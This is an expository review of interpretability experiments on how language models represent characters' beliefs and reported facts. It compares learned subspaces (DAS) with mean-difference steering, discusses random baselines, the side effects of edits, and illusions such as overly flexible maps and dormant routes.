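Researchers can build the direction for an edit by hand, usually as a difference between means, or find it with a search such as DAS. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* compares the two methods on texts that give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mention the object again. The edit replaces part of Qwen2.5-3B's state at the last word, in layer 34 of 36, with the corresponding part from a text about a painting. It succeeds if the model then gives the colour in the painting.

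| Part of the state that the edit replaces | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| The difference between the two means | 0.583 |
| One learned direction | 0.883 |
| Two learned directions | 0.967 |
| Four learned directions | 1.000 |

The hand-built direction, the mean difference, tied with the random one in this run. The exact tie is a coincidence, but the averages over three runs were also close, at 0.59 for the mean difference and 0.56 for random directions. One learned direction averaged 0.96.

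The random floor is high, at 58%, so the learned directions add less than their scores suggest. One learned direction closes 72% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score (0.300 of 0.417). The researchers attribute the floor to leakage, meaning that copying the state along almost any direction also carries over the painting's colour. Measuring how often unedited runs already give that colour would show how much of the 58% the splice causes.

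Learned directions also scored highest in the other two models, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, each tested in a single run. One direction was enough for a perfect score in both models, where the floors were 0.58 and 0.70 respectively.

The comparison favours the learned edits in one respect, because DAS trains its directions on the outcome being scored, while the mean difference isn't trained at all. Scoring on new items doesn't remove this advantage. The results show that a small edit can control the answer at this site, but that the mean difference, the obvious way to construct one, misses the directions that control it.

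### Why a single random direction misleads

In the same study, the researchers also tried steering, which meant adding the mean difference to the state instead of swapping part of it. This changed the answer in 48% of cases. For comparison, they steered with 20 random directions of the same length. Each changed between 16% and 58% of answers, with a mean of 40%, so the result for the mean difference was well within the random range.

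The researchers tried each direction at several strengths and kept the best result. They had to do this for the random directions too, because picking the best of several attempts raises the score even for a meaningless direction.

With only one random direction, the conclusion would have depended on which direction was drawn. Three separate draws at one layer gave results from 2% to 57%, so steering at 48% would seem 46 percentage points better than the lowest draw but worse than the highest. Even 20 draws allow only a coarse test, because the smallest possible p-value, when the real direction outperforms all of them, is 1/21, or just under 5%.

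Random directions can also change the results. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers an OLMo model as it writes stories. At the two strengths where steering worked both ways, one random direction lowered the main measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction raised the measure by 24 and 34 points relative to the random one. Comparing the intended direction only with the unedited model would have mixed the two effects.

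Matching the length of the directions doesn't make them equally disruptive. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, describe the disturbance from a small edit as approximately

disturbance ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here v is a direction of length 1, c is the strength of the edit, and F describes how sensitive the model's next-word probabilities are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times larger for one direction than for another, an edit along the first direction needs only a tenth of the strength to disturb the model equally. The team therefore chose a strength for each direction so that every edit changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

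One experiment compared 960 control directions in Qwen3-14B with a steering vector that makes the model less inclined to agree with a user's mistakes. None of the 320 fully random directions matched the steering vector's average effect. This is a weak test, because almost all of them were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

Another 320 directions came from a stricter control, which randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The reversals are meant to remove the intended contrast but often fail to. Suppose four pairs have differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose mean is (3, 0). Reversing the last one gives a mean of (1.5, 0.5). Once stretched back to the original length, this vector is close to the original mean, with a cosine of 0.95. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the directions made this way had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction.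 Four had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it.

This may explain a puzzling control result in the experiment on Alice's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues also computed a direction after shuffling the labels for true and false belief. Adding it lowered true-belief accuracy from 92.9% to 78.2%, about half the drop caused by the real direction and twice the drop caused by a random one. If the shuffled direction kept part of the real contrast, as in Luo's experiments, some of its effect would come from the signal that shuffling was meant to remove.

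### Why mean differences work in the belief stories

Mean differences did no better than chance on the paintings. But when Sahin's team applied them to 22 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model's answers about Alice moved by more than 20 logits. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

One difference is that the painting study counts changed answers, while the result for the heads is a shift in logits, which doesn't show how many answers changed. The residual-stream experiment shows that a mean difference can move the logits a long way and still change no more answers than a random direction does. But this difference in measure can't be the whole explanation, because the same direction changed far more true-belief answers than the random one did.

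The two studies also edited different parts of the model. Sahin's team edited heads it had already found to affect belief answers, and it edited them before most of the answer heads had acted. The painting study edited the whole residual stream near the end of the model. Learned directions still work at this late site, but a mean taken over the whole stream may include many differences unrelated to the choice of colour.

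The strength of the two edits is hard to compare because one changes the outputs of 22 heads and the other adds a single vector in one place. The edits were also made to different models, an instruction-trained model with 14 billion parameters and a base model with 3 billion.

The consistency of the examples may also matter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that when individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel out and their mean is short. In the datasets where steering worked worst, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as their mean. The belief prompts come from only three story templates, so their differences may point in unusually similar directions. Measuring how similar the directions are in both sets of texts would test this.

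The random baseline is unlikely to be the reason. For the edits to the heads, Sahin's team drew a new random direction for every prompt and head, so no single draw had much influence. To find out which of the other differences matters, researchers would have to run both kinds of edit on the same model and score each one both ways.

### Side effects

A stronger edit doesn't necessarily change more answers in the intended way. Sahin's team tried eight strengths for the residual-stream edit, from 0.5 to 16 times the mean difference. At strength 4, adding the direction on true-belief prompts made the model name the other location 31.1% of the time and neither location 3.6% of the time. At strength 6, the edit mostly broke the model's answers, which named neither location 58.7% of the time and the other location only 10.7% of the time.

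On the false-belief prompts, switches to the other location were most common at a different strength, 8, but at that strength the model named neither location on 32.4% of prompts. The team chose strength 4 for both kinds of prompt, using the same prompts on which it reports the results. The 31.1% is the highest rate of the eight strengths, so it may be somewhat higher than the rate on new prompts.

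At this strength, the edit had little effect on unrelated tasks. On 225 prompts about facts, arithmetic, language and code, the most probable next token stayed the same 98.7% of the time after adding the direction and 91.1% after subtracting it. The edit had a larger effect on simple questions about locations, even though they didn't involve any character's belief. On these questions, adding the direction lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63.

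Adding the false-belief direction to prompts that already described a false belief also reduced accuracy, from 96.9% to 83.1%. If the direction only marked Alice's information as outdated, these answers would have stayed the same or become more certain. The edit was four times the natural difference, so it may push the model into states that it doesn't normally reach. Mistral similarly became less accurate on true beliefs when Zhu and colleagues steered it.

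Steele and colleagues tested for this kind of damage. Their belief router should change the answer when the model would otherwise report reality, and do nothing when the model is already reporting a belief. But in the Qwen models, the splice disrupted some belief answers when it was redundant. The researchers attribute this to the anchor texts, which produce states slightly unlike those the model normally has at a belief question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the router passed this stricter check in three of five runs.

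In Mistral-7B, the redundant splice preserved 66.7% of answers and a random one preserved 63.3%, so the control couldn't distinguish a harmless router from a random edit. The router's perfect success rate covers only cases in which the answer was supposed to change.

Steele's results also depend on which texts the team sampled. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, like the base version, met the accuracy requirement on only one of five samples. The edit's effect was more stable, with transfer between 0.81 and 0.92 on all five, so the weakness at this size is the model's unreliable accuracy on the questions. When a model often gets the task wrong, it is less clear what even a consistent effect reveals about how it tracks beliefs.

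All of these tests use short texts, and in a long conversation the effect of an edit may even reverse. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along a direction that makes a model say "yes" in simple contexts can have the opposite effect at other points in a conversation.

### The reported colour and the conclusion drawn from it

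The most consequential limit concerns whether an edit that changes a model's answer also changes its reasoning. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests whether a model edited to say that a cup is red also treats the cup as red when reasoning. It uses the sorting rule mentioned earlier, which gives blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The model can then answer two questions about a blue cup, what colour it is and who gets it.

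The researchers trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient, then measured how each affected both answers on 240 new items. Qwen2.5-3B applied the rule perfectly before any edit.

| Model | Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
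| Falcon3-3B | the colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | the recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

After the first edit, Qwen would answer that the blue cup is red but still give it to Anna, as if it were blue. The second edit changes the recipient every time, which shows that changes at this site can affect the conclusion.

In Falcon3, the split is partial, so the two answers seem to share more of their computation. The two subspaces are far from aligned in both models, with average cosines of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3. Pythia-2.8B couldn't apply the rule, so it provides no evidence either way.

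The researchers interpret this as a separation between the value that a model reports and the value it reasons with. A more modest reading is that the first search may have missed directions that matter for the rule, because it was rewarded only for changing the colour report. The second subspace may hold the group that a colour belongs to, or even the recipient's name if the model had already applied the rule at that point. On either reading, changing the colour report isn't enough to change everything that depends on the colour. But each number comes from a single training run, and the experiment uses only one rule.

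The text in this task states the cup's colour as a fact, and the rule doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so the result doesn't show that a model separates a character's reported belief from its own predictions about that character. The result still matters here because most of the belief experiments score only the place, drink or colour that the model names. Steele and colleagues say that their texts don't test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs.

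In a matching belief test, researchers would ask the model what Sally thinks and what she will do. Suppose the basket is in the kitchen, the box is in the bedroom and the drawer is in the hall. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to the drawer. The researchers would train a subspace that makes the model answer that Sally thinks the marble is in the box, then ask what she will do next without further training.

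| Question | No edit | Edit changes the belief used for reasoning | Edit changes only the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Sally think the marble is? | basket | box | box |
| Which room will Sally go to for the marble? | kitchen | bedroom | kitchen |
| Where is the marble really? | drawer | drawer | drawer |

Asking for the room is important because if the question were which container Sally will open, the answer would again be "box", and an edit that only replaced one word with another would pass. The third question checks that the edit hasn't also changed the model's view of the world.

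In the closest existing comparison, Zhu and colleagues scored belief and action questions separately. Their steering helped a little with both, but the scores don't show whether the two answers to one story change together. Without edits, the models they compared often did worse on action questions. When the character had a false belief, GPT-4 answered 98% of belief questions and 81% of action questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 69% and 19%. These models are old, but the gap shows that a correct answer about a character's belief doesn't guarantee a matching prediction of the character's action.

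The test therefore needs a check that the model can use a character's belief to predict an action. *Jev-ToM* (2026) has a suitable design that changes only the text. Before asking what a character will do, the researchers insert either the model's own answer about the character's belief or the opposite answer. If the model reads that Sally thinks the marble is in the box and still predicts "kitchen", it isn't using the stated belief. If an internal edit then also left the prediction at "kitchen", the failure might not be due to the edit.

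## Whether a successful transplant shows how the model itself works

Changing a model's answers by editing a trained subspace doesn't prove that the model uses that subspace without the edit. Even if the edit acts on the mechanism the model normally uses, it may show only how a few models handle very simple stories.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how badly a search can mislead. They allow any reversible map φ in place of the rotation in DAS:

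h_new = φ⁻¹(P φ(h_c) + (I − P) φ(h_o))

As before, P keeps the coordinates that come from the counterfactual run. The researchers prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, some φ gives a perfect IIA for practically any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different state in each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it. A complicated enough φ can then act like a lookup table that identifies which inputs the swapped pieces came from and turns the combination into a state that produces the algorithm's predicted answer. With such maps, researchers could "confirm" lookbacks, a shared value slot and separate belief directions in the same model.

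The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". Their flexible map reached 100% IIA even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. A simple rotation's score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

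### How much the usual safeguards help

Steele and colleagues discuss this objection and give several reasons to think their subspaces are more than a good fit. One is that they use only rotations, which the proof doesn't cover. This helps, but rotations can also fit too well. In Sutter's experiments, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the search for a rotation had learned part of the task. Sutter's team finds the results for rotations more convincing but says it can't formally justify that intuition.

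Testing on new items is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map had a low IIA on names it hadn't seen in training, so testing on new words can show when a map is only a lookup table. Steele's test items are new combinations, but they use the same four colours as the training items. The router's transfer from "believes" to "reckons" and "is convinced" is a better test in this respect, because the wording is new.

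Steele's team also points to results that a mere fit would not produce. The value slot found on belief questions also works on reality questions, which the search never used, and there is no reason to expect that from a lookup table for belief questions. The separate routers for belief and reality are weaker evidence, because two searches with different goals could easily find two subspaces that can't replace each other, whether or not the model uses either.

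The best protection is to avoid the search. Prakash and colleagues trained nothing when they copied the whole vector at the final token and the model answered "beer", so overfitting can't explain that result. Sutter's objection therefore applies to the claim that the pointer fills a small subspace, but not to the evidence that the final token holds a pointer.

### Waking up a dormant route

A rotation can mislead even when it works on new words. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how, using a tiny network that outputs the number x it receives. The network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is the third number plus twice the second, and the first has no effect.

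Suppose that x is 2 in the original run and 5 in the counterfactual run.

| What the edit swaps | Hidden numbers after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| The third number | (2, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first number | (5, 0, 2) | 2 |
| The second number | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| The diagonal between the first and second | (3.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 |

The third number carries x through the network, so swapping it changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two numbers has the same effect, although swapping either number alone does nothing. The first number differs between the runs but can't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The diagonal swap uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which changes the output through a route that the unedited network never uses.

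Makelov's team found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the kind of sentence that Sutter's team used. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, which later heads use to pick the right one. The feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. The team used DAS to find one direction inside that feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the right name's logit lead over the wrong name each edit removes.

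| What the edit swaps | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward network, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect on later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name-fetching heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

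In the feed-forward network, the learned direction removes almost half of the lead, while swapping all the hidden units slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the part that later layers can't read is removed, just as the diagonal in the tiny network depends on the ignored first number. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones. They had tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so testing on new items doesn't protect against this illusion.

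An edit in the feed-forward network creates a second signal while the real one flows past in the residual stream. Edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem because everything the model computes at a token position goes into the residual stream there, so no earlier signal at that position can bypass the edit. The direction learned in the residual stream was also close to the one the name-fetching heads respond to most strongly. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

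This is reassuring for the belief experiments, because Prakash's and Steele's teams both edit the residual stream. Sahin and colleagues edit the outputs of individual heads, but they steer along differences between means and don't search for a direction that changes the answer.

### Removing the router from an unedited run

Steele and colleagues also tested their routers without copying anything from another text. They ran the model on an ordinary question and removed the part of its state that lies in the router:

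h_new = (I − W) h

The team removed the router that matched the question, and the table shows accuracy before and after. If the model needs that router to answer belief questions, it should get them wrong after the removal.

| Model | Belief questions | Reality questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Without the belief router, the model's answers shifted toward the other colour, so it tended to report reality. Removing the router that didn't match the question, or a random subspace of the same size, had almost no effect, so general damage doesn't explain the shift. Steele's team concludes that the model uses these directions in normal reading and that the routers are not an illusion.

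The tiny network shows why this conclusion is a little too strong. Removing the illusory diagonal from (2, 0, 2) leaves (1, −1, 2), and the output falls to 0. Removing the third number, which really carries the signal, leaves (2, 0, 0), and the output is again 0. The test can't distinguish the two cases because removal, like a swap, can disturb a dormant route.

Makelov's way of splitting a direction could help test whether the model normally uses the belief router. Researchers would identify the heads that fetch the colour, discard the part of the router that doesn't affect those heads' queries, and repeat the splice. If the answer still changed from "red" to "blue", it would be much more likely that the model normally uses the router. Until someone does this, the best reason to trust the router is that it lies in the residual stream at the final token.

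### Pointers in longer and less regular stories

A transplant can use the model's own mechanism and still give an ambiguous result if the story has too few possible answers. In the food truck stories, for example, "use the stored location" and "prefer Elm Avenue" lead to the same answer. The three-drink stories from Prakash's team reduce this ambiguity, but only where no character can see another.

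Gur-Arieh's team found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models rely less on order, and more on names and direct pointers to words, in the middle of long lists. If belief stories work the same way, copying an ordering pointer into a story with a dozen characters should succeed most often for those mentioned first or last. For the others, the model should sometimes answer with a neighbouring character's drink. Ordering IDs would then be one part of how models find a belief, and two-character stories would exaggerate their importance.

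Prakash and colleagues also ran experiments on BigToM, which has more natural text. Besides the edits to what the protagonist saw and to the answer pointer, they tested whether a person's label works in someone else's story. They put the question from one story after a different story, so that it asked about a person who didn't appear in the text. Llama-3-70B answered "unknown". They then replaced the vector at that person's name with the one from a run on the person's own story. At layers 9 to 28, this changed the answer to a state from the story in the prompt.

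The vector must therefore contain information that also fits the protagonist of a different story. The team identifies this information as the label for "first character", as in the drinks stories. But the questions in BigToM are about the protagonist, so a label for "the main character" or "someone in this story" would work equally well.

ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2025, is much harder. A program generates its stories by varying who enters, who leaves, who moves an object and who tells whom about it, and a search then picks out stories that are difficult for models. Sahin and colleagues cite accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Both models date from 2024, and their scores don't reflect typical performance because the stories were selected for difficulty. Newer models such as GPT-6 Sol can do well on longer stories, at least on the questions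 that You's team wrote about a single character's belief.

We can still learn about the mechanisms from the older scores. GPT-4o made no errors on Steele's stories about painted cups, so a model can be perfect on the kind of template that transplant studies use and still fail almost completely on stories chosen to be hard. Llama-3.1-70B is a close relative of the model in which Prakash's team found lookbacks. A mechanism that works on simple stories is evidently not enough to keep track of many events.

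Sahin's team has not yet tested whether the attention heads it studied affect answers to ExploreToM stories. The test would need a model that answers some of these stories correctly, because a model with 0% accuracy has no correct runs to edit.

### Accuracy by model size

The same requirement limits which models researchers can study. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 open models on the drinks stories and chose the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who sees whom.

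| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (chosen) | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (chosen) | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (chosen) | 88% | 97% |

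Size explains only part of the differences. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did far better than Gemma-3-27B, which is almost four times as large, and instruction training raised the smaller Qwen model from 28% to 95%. Some of these differences may come from how well the models follow the prompt's rules, especially the rule to answer "unknown". Without visibility sentences, "unknown" is the right answer to half of the possible questions, so a model that always named a drink could get at most half right if the questions were evenly mixed, which is close to Gemma's 53%.

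Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models in a way that doesn't depend on following instructions, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the two places in a story. The average accuracy was 56.4%, only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, while neither instruction training nor the amount of training text had a significant independent effect. The best models had 13 billion parameters, though the sample included models with 32 billion. Most open models in this size range are therefore poor subjects for a transplant study, at least with these stories and this test.

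Steele's team found a sharper change between 3 and 7 billion parameters. On the stories with two painters, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed. Qwen2.5-3B leaned toward the last colour, Pythia-2.8B's accuracy halved when the painter in view acted first, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three models with 7 billion parameters answered correctly in either order. But only the Qwen family had a model in both groups, so differences between families may explain part of the change.

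The prompt also affects the results here. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% regardless of the order, so it could use what the observer saw but didn't do so reliably without examples. On texts that state both Anna's belief and the truth, such examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 95% but didn't help the smaller one. Failure on one version of the task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the mechanism, and transplants into small models may miss mechanisms that a better prompt would activate.

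The only evidence in this line of research about the leading closed models of 2026 comes from their answers. These models are more accurate on many belief questions, but that doesn't show whether they use lookbacks, a router or something else. Many of them can also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could write that Sally didn't see the marble move and then read that sentence like any other part of the text. The transplants described here all used models that answer immediately after the question, so they can't show how a belief passes through written reasoning.
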